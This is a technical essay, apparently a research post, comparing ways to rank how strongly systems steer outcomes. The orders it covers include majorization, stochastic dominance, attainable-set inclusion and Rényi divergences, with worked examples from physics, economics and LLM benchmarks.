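Using entropy instead doesn't avoid the choice of a default. For continuous quantities, the usual formula depends on the coordinates, and the version that doesn't requires a reference measure, which is another default. Suppose two systems lay out square fields with sides of up to 100 meters. One always keeps the side below 50 meters, and the other always keeps it between 60 and 100. If all side lengths are equally likely by default, these targets cover 50 and 40 percent of the possibilities, so the second target is narrower. If all areas are equally likely, they cover 25 and 64 percent,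 so the first target is narrower.

The post accepts that the size of a target depends on someone's uncertainty, because its purpose is to explain when thinking of a system as an optimizer helps people predict what will happen. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that whether a system is an agent depends on choices about its boundary, the causal variables, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. The boundary also affects the default. In an example they take from Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick that could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. An observer who wants to know what would happen without the system has to decide whether to remove the stick too.

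*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. The objection is weaker against a comparison that states its default. A car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but it is a matter of fact once the frame is fixed. Similarly, it is a fact that A2 relatively majorizes A1 against an even default, but it would be a mistake to state this without naming the default.

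### Merging and splitting outcomes

Suppose a third system, A3, produces the four outcomes with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). A1's probabilities are (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The largest one, two and three probabilities sum to 0.5, 1 and 1 for A1, and to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 for A3, so A1 strictly majorizes A3.

If the observer merges the two best outcomes into one and the two worst into another, A1's probabilities become (0.5, 0.5) and A3's become (0.8, 0.2), so A3 strictly majorizes A1. The default is uniform both before and after the merger, so relative majorization reverses as well.

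| | A1 | A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) |
| KL divergence from the default | 1.00 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Two outcomes | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| KL divergence from the default | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |

A1 controls which member of each pair occurs, but not which pair occurs. A3 does the opposite. Merging each pair into one outcome therefore hides all of A1's effect and none of A3's. This is a problem for majorization because its main attraction is that the observer doesn't need to know which outcomes matter, and choosing which differences to list is already partly a judgment about that.

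Merging outcomes cannot reverse some rankings. If one system works every day and an identical one is switched off on half the days, the second system's distribution is a mixture of the first's and the default. This remains true after any merger, so the full-time system always ranks at least as high.

Splitting an outcome can also reverse the ordinary majorization order, even if the new distinction is irrelevant. Over two outcomes, (0.6, 0.4) majorizes (0.5, 0.5). If the observer divides the first outcome into three equally likely versions, the distributions become (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) and (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2), and now the second majorizes the first. Relative majorization avoids this problem if the observer splits the default in the same proportions, because the ratios of achieved to default probability don't change.

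First-order dominance is more stable. Merging two neighboring levels of the ranking removes one of the required comparisons and leaves the others unchanged, so dominance still holds, although strict dominance may become a tie. For example, A1 dominates the default over four outcomes but ties with it when they are merged into two.

Merging outcomes can also create dominance. Over four outcomes, A1 and A3 are incomparable because A1 is more likely to reach the best outcome and A3 is more likely to reach the upper half. Merging the four outcomes into an upper and a lower half leaves only the second comparison, so A3 dominates. A finer list may undo this ranking but cannot reverse it, because a reversed ranking would also hold after the merger. This applies only to merging neighboring outcomes, since a merger of the best and worst would have no clear place in the order of outcomes.

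### Deciding in stages

Gottwald and Braun study mergers as a way to divide a decision into two stages, first choosing a group of options and then choosing an option within it. They measure the first stage by the score that remains after merging each group into a single outcome, and the second by the average score within the groups.

They state that for every score that averages a convex function of the probability ratios, deciding all at once scores at least as high as deciding in stages, but this isn't true in general. Suppose four options are equally likely by default, and the decision-maker ends with probabilities (0.1, 0, 0.45, 0.45). Under the squared divergence, deciding all at once scores 0.66. Choosing between the first pair and the second scores 0.64, and choosing within the pairs adds 0.10, for a total of 0.74. In the proof, they treat an uneven default as an even one by dividing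 the options into equally likely pieces, but they don't account for the change in the number of pieces when options merge.

Merging options still never raises any of these scores, which is a weaker guarantee. In the example, the score falls from 0.66 to 0.64. With KL divergence, the scores for each stage always add up to the total, so we can also see exactly where any drop comes from. Merging each pair lowers A1's score by 1 bit, the full contribution of its choice within the pairs. A3's score stays the same because A3 leaves that choice to chance.

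### Why physics requires a choice of variables

Listing every physical detail does not avoid these problems. The laws of physics are reversible at the finest level, so two different states never turn into the same one. As an isolated system changes, its probabilities move to different states, but their values stay the same. Majorization ignores which state has which probability, so the final distribution always ties with the initial one.

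Even under a slightly coarser description, an isolated system's final distribution never strictly majorizes its initial one, however skillfully one part of the system steers the rest. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) divides the possible states into cells of equal size and assumes that the next cell depends only on the current one. Without heat transfer, the changes then follow a doubly stochastic matrix, which can never make a distribution more concentrated.

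Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* uses an example to show how steering is still possible. A switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Someone can force it to the safe setting, 1, but must put one bit of entropy somewhere else, for instance by sending a photon of waste heat into space. In a simplified version, the device that sets the switch emits a photon only if the switch was at 0.

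| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at 0, no photon | 0.5 | 0 |
| Switch at 1, no photon | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch at 0, photon | 0 | 0 |
| Switch at 1, photon | 0 | 0.5 |

Majorization ranks the two columns as equal. If the observer lists only the position of the switch, the probabilities go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), which is as concentrated as possible. If the observer lists only whether there is a photon, they go from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the device seems to have made the world less orderly. Yudkowsky argues that people care about the switch and not the photon, and that without such a distinction the second law of thermodynamics would rule out optimization altogether. A commenter asked whether a mind that cared only about photons would see someone producing a photon and hitting the switch by accident, and nothing in the table favors one reading over the other.

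Daniel C, who has worked with Ebtekar on these questions, describes three ways for an agent to reduce the entropy of one part of the world. It can release waste heat into the environment, record information in its own memory, or use information it already has. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules, can do the last two in turn, first copying the state of the gas into its empty memory and then using the copy to put the gas into a standard state. Each step is reversible because one copy of the original state always remains. Clearing the memory as well would destroy the last copy, so the demon would have to release that entropy elsewhere.

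Daniel C also argues that entropy should be objective, because the demon's ability to sort the gas can't depend on what an onlooker believes. Ebtekar and Hutter base their definition on Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure that Ruffini also uses, so it doesn't require anyone's probabilities, but it does require a choice of cells and of a programming language. They calculate that even if translating between two languages took a 12-gigabyte program, the resulting difference in entropy would be negligible in physical units. But 12 gigabytes is about 100 billion bits, and A1 and A2 differ by less than one bit on KL divergence. The definition also doesn't settle whether to look at the switch or the photon.

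### When to look

An observer also has to decide when to record the outcome. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is intact one step later and broken a few steps after that. Krakovna and colleagues note that comparing the agent's action with inaction at a single later time misses any effects after that time. They instead include every later step and give less weight to distant ones, so the observer has to choose how quickly the weights fall rather than a single date.

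Waiting can reverse a ranking in the same way as merging. Suppose A1 and A3 stop acting, and random events then mix the best outcome with the second-best and the third-best with the worst. A1's distribution becomes even, while A3's stays at (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). A1 majorized A3 before the mixing, but A3 now majorizes A1. Dominance can change over time too, because a system that gets better outcomes early may get stuck with worse ones later. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* avoids choosing when to compare systems by treating whole histories as the outcomes, but using dominance would then require ranking the histories.

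### Which orders suffer most

Majorization depends most on the default and on how outcomes are listed, because it has no ranking of outcomes to limit their effect. Its supporters can reply that some lists are natural. A chess player, for example, chooses among the legal moves, and nobody has to decide how to divide them up. That reply holds for Gottwald and Braun's original subject, the probabilities of decisions, but the consequences of a decision rarely come with such a list.

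Expected bits uses a ranking of the outcomes, but merging outcomes can still reverse its verdict. A1 scores 1.21 bits over the four original outcomes and A2 scores 0.99. After the observer merges the four outcomes into an upper and a lower half, A1 scores 0.5 and A2 still scores 0.99.

Comparing attainable sets avoids both problems. It needs no default, and if one system can produce every distribution that another can, merging outcomes doesn't change that, whether or not the outcomes are neighbors.

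| | Needs a default to compare two systems | Merging neighboring outcomes can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| First-order dominance | No | No |
| Inclusion of attainable sets | No | No |
| Expected bits | Yes | Yes |
| Majorization | Assumes an even one | Yes |
| Relative majorization | Yes | Yes |

If we treat the outcome as a signal of whether the system was on, Blackwell's order is the same as relative majorization, so it depends just as much on how outcomes are listed. An observer who merges the pairs can no longer detect A1.

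## How often are two systems incomparable, and is that a defect?

A finer list of outcomes also creates more ways for first-order dominance to fail to rank two systems. How often this happens depends on where the two distributions come from.

### Distributions drawn at random

Suppose we draw two distributions over *n* ranked outcomes at random, with all distributions equally likely. First-order dominance ranks the pair with probability 2/*n*, which is 50 percent for four outcomes and 2 percent for a hundred. *Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization* (Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues, 2024) proves this using a theorem about random walks. A shorter proof uses the cyclic lemma.

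For each outcome, we subtract the second system's probability from the first's, then write the differences, which sum to zero, around a circle in the order of the ranking. We can start anywhere and keep a running total once around the circle. If we start just after the point where the total is lowest, it never falls below zero, so the first system dominates under the ranking that begins there. From any other start, the total is negative when it reaches that low point. Unless there are ties, exactly one of the *n* starting points therefore makes the first system dominate. Likewise, only the start just after the highest point makes the second dominate. If the distributions are random, every starting point is equally likely, so each system dominates with probability 1/*n*.

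For A1 and A2, the differences from best to worst are 0.5, −0.99, 0.5 and −0.01.

| Ranking starts with | Running totals before the last outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.5, −0.49, 0.01 | Incomparable |
| Second | −0.99, −0.49, −0.5 | A2 dominates |
| Third | 0.5, 0.49, 0.99 | A1 dominates |
| Worst | −0.01, 0.49, −0.5 | Incomparable |

This table keeps the two distributions fixed and varies only the ranking. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes, each system dominates the other in 6, and the two are incomparable in the remaining 12. The formula therefore applies to any two systems, however they arose, if the ranking is unrelated to their behavior. The only exceptions are pairs that give the same total probability to some group of outcomes smaller than the full set.

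Majorization sorts each system's probabilities separately, so this proof doesn't carry over. With three outcomes, a direct calculation shows that majorization ranks 75 percent of random pairs, compared with 67 percent for first-order dominance. Interest in cases with more outcomes came from quantum physics. In 1999 Michael Nielsen showed that majorization determines when two distant parties can convert one shared quantum state into another. He conjectured that for large systems, almost no pair of states allows such a conversion.

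Jain, Kwan and Michelen (2024) proved the conjecture in *Entangled States Are Typically Incomparable*. They also studied distributions drawn uniformly. Cunden, Facchi and colleagues (2020) had already shown, in *Generic aspects of the resource theory of quantum coherence*, that the chance of two such distributions being comparable tends to zero as the number of outcomes grows. The 2020 paper also simulated a million pairs at each of several sizes, from 2 to 1,024 outcomes. The chance that one distribution majorizes the other fell roughly as *n*^(−0.41), where *n* is the number of outcomes, so doubling *n* cuts the chance by about a quarter.

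Jain and colleagues could prove only a much slower rate, of order (*n*/log *n*)^(−1/16). Ignoring the logarithm, *n* has to grow 65,536-fold to halve this bound. The idea behind the proof is that for any single *k*, the two distributions are equally likely to have the larger sum of their *k* largest probabilities. Comparisons at widely separated values of *k* are almost independent, so when there are many of them, the same distribution is unlikely to have the larger sum in every one.

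Attainable sets are comparable even less often. Suppose two systems each have fewer actions than there are outcomes, and we draw each action's outcome distribution at random. The mixtures of one system's actions form a set with zero volume in the space of all outcome distributions. With probability 1, the other system's distributions fall outside that set, so the two systems are incomparable.

Cunden and colleagues measure how far a pair is from being comparable by dividing one system's chance of reaching each level by the other's and taking the smallest ratio. A ratio of 1 means the system in the numerator dominates. For random pairs that fall short of dominance, the smallest ratio is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so many of these pairs aren't close to dominance. For majorization, the corresponding ratio tends to 1 as the list grows. Long random distributions are almost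 equally concentrated, so tiny differences decide whether majorization ranks them. Real systems may differ far more in concentration, as A1 and A2 do, so the limit of zero is a poor guide to how often majorization would rank them.

### Real systems are not random draws

Real systems are often related to the ranking because someone built or selected them to do well on it. Any two members of the best-of-*n* family are comparable, however finely the options are ranked. Systems that differ only in how strongly they steer in one direction may also be comparable.

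But regular distributions can also be less comparable than random ones. Suppose the results of two systems follow normal distributions, the first with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The first system does better in practically every run, but the two are incomparable at first order because the second is more likely to score above 110, which is 100 standard deviations above either average. Any two normal distributions with different standard deviations are incomparable at first order. Second-order dominance ranks this pair, since the first system has both the higher average and the smaller spread.

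Selection can also make comparable pairs rarer. If a developer discards every design that another design dominates, the remaining designs are all incomparable or tied. Someone surveying the systems in use would then find few dominance relations, even if dominance had decided most of the earlier choices between designs.

An observer usually has only a sample of results from each system. If both samples contain *m* results from the same continuous source, the probability that one sample dominates the other is 2/(*m* + 1), or 18 percent for 10 results and 2 percent for 100. This follows from the formula for random distributions. We can rescale the results to be uniform between 0 and 1 without changing their order. Cunden and colleagues use the fact that the running totals of a random distribution over *n* outcomes have the same joint distribution as *n* − 1 of these rescaled results sorted by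 size. Comparing two samples of *m* results is therefore the same problem as comparing two random distributions over *m* + 1 outcomes.

If two samples come from the same source, the correct verdict is a tie. But an observer with 10 results from each will wrongly see dominance almost one time in five, and with 100 results from each will almost always see incomparability. More data brings the two curves closer together, but they still cross. An observer therefore needs a statistical test before treating either dominance or incomparability in a sample as a fact about the systems.

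### Classifiers and language models

In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022) compared eight classification methods on 16 data sets, using accuracy and two other standard measures of quality. One result counted as better than another only if it was at least as good on all three measures. First-order dominance ranked 2 of the 28 pairs of methods, or 7 percent. In both pairs, a method that combines many small decision trees ranked above a single tree.

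This share is low even compared with chance. Two independent samples of 16 results from identical methods would be comparable on a single measure 12 percent of the time. Dominance is harder to achieve when three measures must agree.

Jansen and colleagues then used a more permissive order that takes into account the sizes of the differences on each measure. It can also exclude utility functions that treat a real difference as smaller than a chosen threshold. With the threshold at zero, gradient boosting already ranked above all the other methods. At the highest possible threshold, the order ranked 26 of the 28 pairs. But these rankings describe only the sample, and none of those at the zero threshold remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

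*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) applied dominance to language models, using 5,000 samples and combining eight automatic measures into one score for each response. The models' curves gave no clear first-order ranking. Second-order dominance, which compares averages over the worst results, separated them more clearly. One model, Flan-T5, came sixth by average win rate but close to last by dominance. Win rate measures how often a model beats its rivals, but not how bad its worst responses are. A follow-up paper, *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024), compares models on several measures jointly, without first combining them into one score.

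*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when someone insists on a complete ranking. It examines a benchmark that records several measures for language models on 57 subjects. The results for three older models answering formal logic questions follow, with shorter times and lengths counted as better.

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
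| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Every model beats each of the others on at least one measure, so a partial order that requires agreement on all three measures leaves every pair unranked. Majority rule across the measures ranks every pair, but the rankings form a cycle. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two measures to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. A search over sets of three measures found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

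Averaging each model's rank across the measures avoids cycles, but adding another model can then reverse the order of two already on the list. In one subject, adding a weak model, Llama-2, to a list of 15 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had ranked above. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals like this in 44 subjects. Adding a system can't change the result of a dominance comparison between two others, because the result depends only on those two.

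Voting among the measures works well for producing a complete ranking if the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower as they get farther from it in either direction. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues tested, 1,426 (about 41 percent) met this condition in all 57 subjects.

Ranking systems by pass rate leaves no incomparable pairs, because passing and failing are the only outcomes. But sampling error can still make the ranking unreliable. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested language models on 413 legal research questions and ranked them by pass rate. Only 2 of the 12 adjacent pairs differed significantly. At the top, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 42.9 percent and GPT-5.5 passed 40.0 percent. Claude passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed and failed 39 that GPT-5.5 passed. Someone who cares which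 questions a model passes could call the two incomparable, even though their pass rates can be ordered.

### When nothing is best by every measure

Even an order that leaves many pairs unranked may place one option above all the others. Loomis and Crutchfield (2018), in *Strong and Weak Optimizations in Classical and Quantum Models of Stochastic Processes*, look for the model of a random process that needs the least memory. A predictive model keeps track of a hidden state, and it needs less memory when the probabilities of its states are more concentrated. If one model's state distribution majorizes another's, the first model needs no more memory than the second by any of the measures they consider.

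Among the classical models of a process, there is always one whose distribution over states majorizes all the others. We can take any model and merge all the states that predict the same future. This pools their probabilities, so the new distribution majorizes the old one. Every model of the process reduces to the same smallest model in this way.

Quantum models can use even less memory, but sometimes none of them is smallest by every measure. Loomis and Crutchfield prove this for a process with three states that stays where it is with probability 2/3 and moves to each of the other two with probability 1/6. One quantum model has the distribution (8/9, 1/18, 1/18), and another has (1/2, 1/2, 0). The first has lower entropy, 0.61 bits compared with 1 bit, but it needs a quantum system with three dimensions, while the second needs only two. Majorization can't rank them, for the same reason it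 can't rank the two states of the gas described earlier.

No other quantum model of the allowed kind fits in two dimensions, so no model can match both the first model's entropy and the second's size. The first is preferable for storing many copies together, where entropy matters, and the second for building a single device, where the number of dimensions matters. Here, the two models are incomparable because there is a real trade-off between them. Majorization gives a clear answer for classical models, so the trade-off comes from the quantum models and not from a general weakness in the order.

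### The dispute over incomplete rankings

The economist Amartya Sen defended incomplete rankings on similar grounds. *On Economic Inequality* (1973) compares income distributions by their Lorenz curves, which is majorization applied to shares of income. When two curves cross, this method can't rank them. For example, the poorest tenth may have a smaller share of income in one country, while the richest tenth has a larger share in the other. Sen argued that a measure that ranks every such pair may be more precise than the idea of inequality itself.

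Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) addresses the objection that people have to choose even when they can't rank their options. A chooser needs only an option that no other option beats, which need not be at least as good as every other. In Sen's example, Buridan's ass starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. Even if it can't rank them, both are better than starving, so it has good reason to eat either one.

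Sen also distinguished gaps that more information or thought might close from gaps that remain when the comparison is complete. A1 and A2 could illustrate either. If the outcomes have values that the observer hasn't yet measured, measuring them may settle the comparison. If the outcomes have only a ranking, there is nothing more to measure and the gap remains. Incomparability is harder to defend for the two normal distributions. Their curves cross only at a score that neither system will ever reach, so hardly anyone would think this conflict worth reporting.

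Critics say that an order that leaves so many pairs incomparable is of little use for decisions. To train a model with it, researchers often maximize the average score among models that dominate a fixed reference model. But as Cen and colleagues point out, two of these models can have the same average even though one dominates the other, so maximizing the average does not favor the better one.

The set of undominated options can also be too large to help, even though Sen's reply shows that choosing from it is reasonable. If we draw ten systems at random over a hundred ranked outcomes, each has at most a 9 percent chance of being dominated by another, so on average at least 9.1 of the ten remain. Similarly, first-order dominance eliminated only one of the eight classifiers.

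Incomparability can also lead someone to lose money over a series of choices. In the earlier flat example, the north flat stayed incomparable with the south flat after its rent fell by 20. Someone offered the discounted north flat could swap it for the south flat, then swap that for the north flat at full price. Neither swap is for something that ranks lower, but together they leave the person paying 20 a month more for the same flat. The person can avoid this by refusing anything that ranks below an option already given up. This requires remembering past options, but not deciding what a minute of travel is worth.

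An observer who only wants to measure steering doesn't have to make such choices, and for them the rarity of dominance is useful. The cyclic lemma also applies when one of the two distributions is an even default. If a system's effects had nothing to do with a ranking of a hundred outcomes, it would dominate that default only 1 percent of the time. Dominance is therefore fairly strong evidence that the system's effects line up with the ranking, though not that the system has a goal. Under majorization, every system ranks at or above an even default, so ranking there is no evidence that a system's effects line up with the ranking of outcomes.

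## Can the gaps be closed without choosing a utility function?

An observer who wants more comparisons than dominance or majorization provides can keep the order but require less than full agreement. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have found several ways to do this. None starts from a utility function over the outcomes, but each adds an assumption that partly takes the place of one.

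### A short list of scores

One idea is to pick a few scores and rank one system above another when all the scores agree. Majorization over *n* outcomes already works this way, and its scores are the sums of the *k* largest probabilities for each *k* from 1 to *n* − 1.

These sums are less useful individually. The distribution (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) strictly majorizes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but the first sum is the same for both because the largest probability in each is 0.5. With three or more outcomes, each sum stays the same under some strict increases in majorization. Entropy changes with every strict increase, so it is a *strict* score. Hack and colleagues want strict scores because physicists find equilibrium states by maximizing entropy. A score that can stay the same while a system becomes more mixed may reach its maximum at a state that isn't an equilibrium.

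As mentioned earlier, no finite list of strict scores reproduces majorization over three or more outcomes. The proof uses two rows of distributions, shown here with convenient numbers, where *x* runs from 0.5 to 0.6:

upper row: (*x*, 0.95 − *x*, 0.05)

lower row: (*x*, 0.85 − *x*, 0.15)

Concentration increases with *x* along each row, and each upper distribution majorizes the lower one with the same *x*. But a lower distribution with a larger *x* is incomparable with an upper one with a smaller *x*, because the lower one has a larger top probability but a smaller sum of its two largest probabilities.

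Suppose a finite list of strict scores reproduced all this. Fix some *x*. Every lower distribution further along the row, however close to *x*, must have a higher value than the upper distribution at *x* on some score. Because the list is finite, this must hold on a single score for lower distributions arbitrarily close to *x*. That score is also strictly higher for the upper distribution at *x* than for the lower one at *x*, so it must jump at *x* along the lower row. Therefore, at every *x*, some score must jump. But a score that never falls along the row can jump at only countably many values of *x*, and there are uncountably many. The sums avoid the problem because they aren't strict. The first sum is the same for the upper and lower distributions at *x*, so it doesn't have to jump.

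An infinite list of scores does work. It has one score for every *k* and every positive rational number *q*, equal to *q* times the sum of the *k* largest probabilities, minus the entropy. For the two states of the gas described earlier, with *k* = 1 and *q* = 1, the half-and-half state scores −0.50 and the gathered state −0.58. With *q* = 2 they score 0 and 0.08, so the two scores rank the states in opposite orders, as they should for an incomparable pair. Other pairs need a larger *q*, and no finite set of values is enough for every pair.

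With two outcomes and an even default, entropy alone reproduces the order. Hack and colleagues show that if the default is at all uneven, reproducing the order for just two outcomes takes infinitely many strict scores, although two scores are enough if they need not be strict.

A finite list of strict scores never contradicts majorization, so if it fails to reproduce the order, it must rank some pairs that majorization leaves incomparable. Which pairs it ranks depends on the scores in the list. For example, entropy and the sum of squares together rank the two states of the gas, but adding the sum of cubes leaves them unranked. The observer therefore still has to choose the scores, even without deciding which outcomes are good.

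### What most utility functions prefer

Inclusion of attainable sets requires one option to be at least as good as another under every utility function, so a natural relaxation is to require this only for most of them. Because there are infinitely many utility functions, this requires some way to count them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) starts with one utility function and reassigns its values to the outcomes in every possible way. It then counts how many of the resulting functions make each option the better one. One option ranks at least as high as another if its count is at least as large for every starting utility function.

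*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the method to agents that don't choose optimally. In one example, Pac-Man can turn left into a ghost and die, or turn right and reach either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings. A fruit gets the highest value in four of them, so turning right is best twice as often as turning left. A similar result holds for any procedure that changes its choice suitably when someone permutes its settings. It fails for an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its settings.

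The vote can't rank two fixed distributions such as A1 and A2. With the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, A1 does better under 12 of the 24 assignments and A2 under the other 12. With 10, 2, 1 and 0, A1 wins by 14 to 10, but with 10, 9, 8 and 0, A2 wins by the same margin. Negating a utility function reverses which of two fixed distributions has the higher expected utility, so if one set of values gives one system a majority, the negated values give the other system the same majority.

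Attainable sets are different because each system can respond to the goal. In the earlier example, X can guarantee outcome 1 or outcome 2 but can't produce outcome 3, while Y can aim for any of the three and produce it with probability 0.8, with probability 0.1 for each of the others.

| Values assigned in every order | Goals on which X does better | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
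| 1, 1, 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.9 |

X wins the vote by at least two to one for any set of values that aren't all equal, since the best outcome is usually one that X can guarantee. The vote therefore ranks X above Y, although the two are incomparable under inclusion. But it doesn't account for the size of each win or loss. In the first row, X wins twice by 0.2 and loses once by 0.8, so Y has the higher average.

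Majority votes can also be cyclic. Suppose three systems each always produce a different outcome, and three goals assign those outcomes the values 1, 2 and 3 in rotation, a pattern given in a comment on the forum version of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Each system then beats one of the others under two of the three goals and loses to the remaining one under two of the three.

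| | Goal a | Goal b | Goal c |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| System 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| System 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

System 1 beats system 2 on goals b and c, system 2 beats system 3 on a and c, and system 3 beats system 1 on a and b. Each majority consists of different goals, so the majority comparisons form a cycle and can't rank the systems. *Natural Abstraction* reports a computer-checked cycle of the same kind among sensors, even when every assignment of values to outcomes counts equally.

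The commenter suggested adding up the values instead of counting wins. *Natural Abstraction* develops this into two measures that can't produce cycles, because each gives every system its own number. One is the average utility the system can attain across the goals. The other is the chance that it is the best system on a fixed list, which depends on what else is on the list. Each of the three systems in the table is best on one goal, but if system 3 is removed, system 1 becomes best on two.

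An observer can then require a higher average for every *symmetric* distribution of goals, which gives equal weight to goals that differ only by an allowed relabeling of outcomes. This is a partial order that ranks more pairs than inclusion does. *Natural Abstraction* proves that one system ranks at least as high as another if some relabeling fits the second's attainable set inside the first's. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the post leaves open what the exact condition is. In Pac-Man, turning right ranks above turning left because relabeling death as the cherry puts it among the outcomes available on the right. X and Y remain incomparable, as their averages show.

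Relabeling also lets a machine that can cause either of two disasters outrank one that can cause only the single good outcome. The observer can forbid swaps between good and bad outcomes, but only by judging which outcomes are good. Giving the permuted goals equal weight is also an assumption. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that people may be more likely to specify some of these goals than others. If an observer knows how likely a training process is to produce each goal, those probabilities are a better guide than equal weights, but they may not be symmetric.

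### Repeating the task

Two incomparable systems can become comparable when each performs the same task many times. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) studies this for signals about two possible states. One signal dominates another in large samples if *n* independent readings of the first rank above *n* of the second for every large enough *n*. When the two states are "system on" and "system off", this ordering extends relative majorization to repeated runs.

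The test uses *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. For an achieved distribution *p* and a default *d*,

R*ₜ*(*p*, *d*) = log₂(sum over all outcomes *x* of *p*(*x*)*ᵗ* × *d*(*x*)¹⁻*ᵗ*) ÷ (*t* − 1)

A larger *t* gives more weight to outcomes that the system makes much more likely. At *t* = 1 the formula is undefined, but its limit is KL divergence. At *t* = 2 the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of 1 plus the squared divergence, and as *t* grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio of achieved to default probability. Mu and colleagues prove that one signal dominates another in large samples exactly when its Rényi divergences, both from *p* to *d* and from *d* to *p*, are higher for every positive *t*. They assume that all the ratios are finite and above zero, and that the two signals differ in both their largest and their smallest ratio.

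The condition is necessary because Rényi divergences add across independent runs and garbling never increases them. If one system's total over *n* runs is higher than another's, its divergence for a single run is higher too. Proving that the condition is sufficient is harder and uses estimates of how rarely long runs stray from their averages.

One of their examples can be restated in terms of steering. By default, results are spread evenly over a finely divided ranking. A gradual system favors results more the better they are, with a density of ½ + *s* at position *s*, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. It reaches the upper half 62.5 percent of the time and the top tenth 14.5 percent of the time. A coarse system reaches the upper half 63 percent of the time but has no preference within either half, so it reaches the top tenth only 12.6 percent of the time. Relative majorization doesn't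 rank the two systems because each is better at hitting one of these targets. However, the gradual system has higher Rényi divergences, so it ranks higher once the number of runs is large enough.

When there are few runs, adding one can remove dominance. In another of their examples, one signal dominates with two readings but not with three. Some gaps never close, such as the earlier one between (11/12, 1/12) and (1/3, 2/3) with a default of (2/3, 1/3). The second system has the larger maximum ratio of achieved to default probability, 2 against 1.375, but the first has the larger maximum ratio of default to achieved, 4 against 2. Their Rényi divergences therefore give conflicting rankings, and the systems remain incomparable over any number of runs.

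Mu and colleagues gave only necessary conditions for more than two states, a case that matters when a system responds to several instructions. *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples* (Farooq, Fritz, Haapasalo and Tomamichel, 2023) solves most of the remaining problem. It defines Rényi-like measures that compare all the states at once, and proves that if every state allows the same readings, strictly higher values guarantee dominance with enough repetitions. For dominance to hold, the values must be at least equal.

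Another way to handle many states is to consider fewer decisions. Chen (2025), in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, ranks one signal above another when the first is at least as valuable in every problem with only two actions. With two states this order is the same as Blackwell's, but with more states it ranks additional pairs from a single reading. It suits an observer who cares about yes-or-no decisions, but it may overlook a difference that matters when there are three options.

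Repetition doesn't require the observer to say which outcomes are good, but the outcome is now a whole sequence of results, and the comparison covers goals defined over sequences. Someone who will run a system once and wants a result in the upper half should still choose the coarse system, whatever the long-run ranking.

### An unrelated helper

The distributions (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) are incomparable under majorization, because the first has the larger top probability (0.5 against 0.4) but the smaller sum of its top two (0.75 against 0.8). In 1999 the physicists Daniel Jonathan and Martin Plenio showed that adding an unrelated random process can make them comparable. Suppose each system runs beside an independent biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. There are now eight possible outcomes, each a pair such as "second outcome and tails".

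| Sum of the *k* largest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system with coin | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second system with coin | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1 |

The first system now majorizes the second, with a tie at *k* = 4. Physicists call the coin a *catalyst* because it helps a change happen while its own distribution stays the same. They call the extended order *catalytic majorization* or *trumping*.

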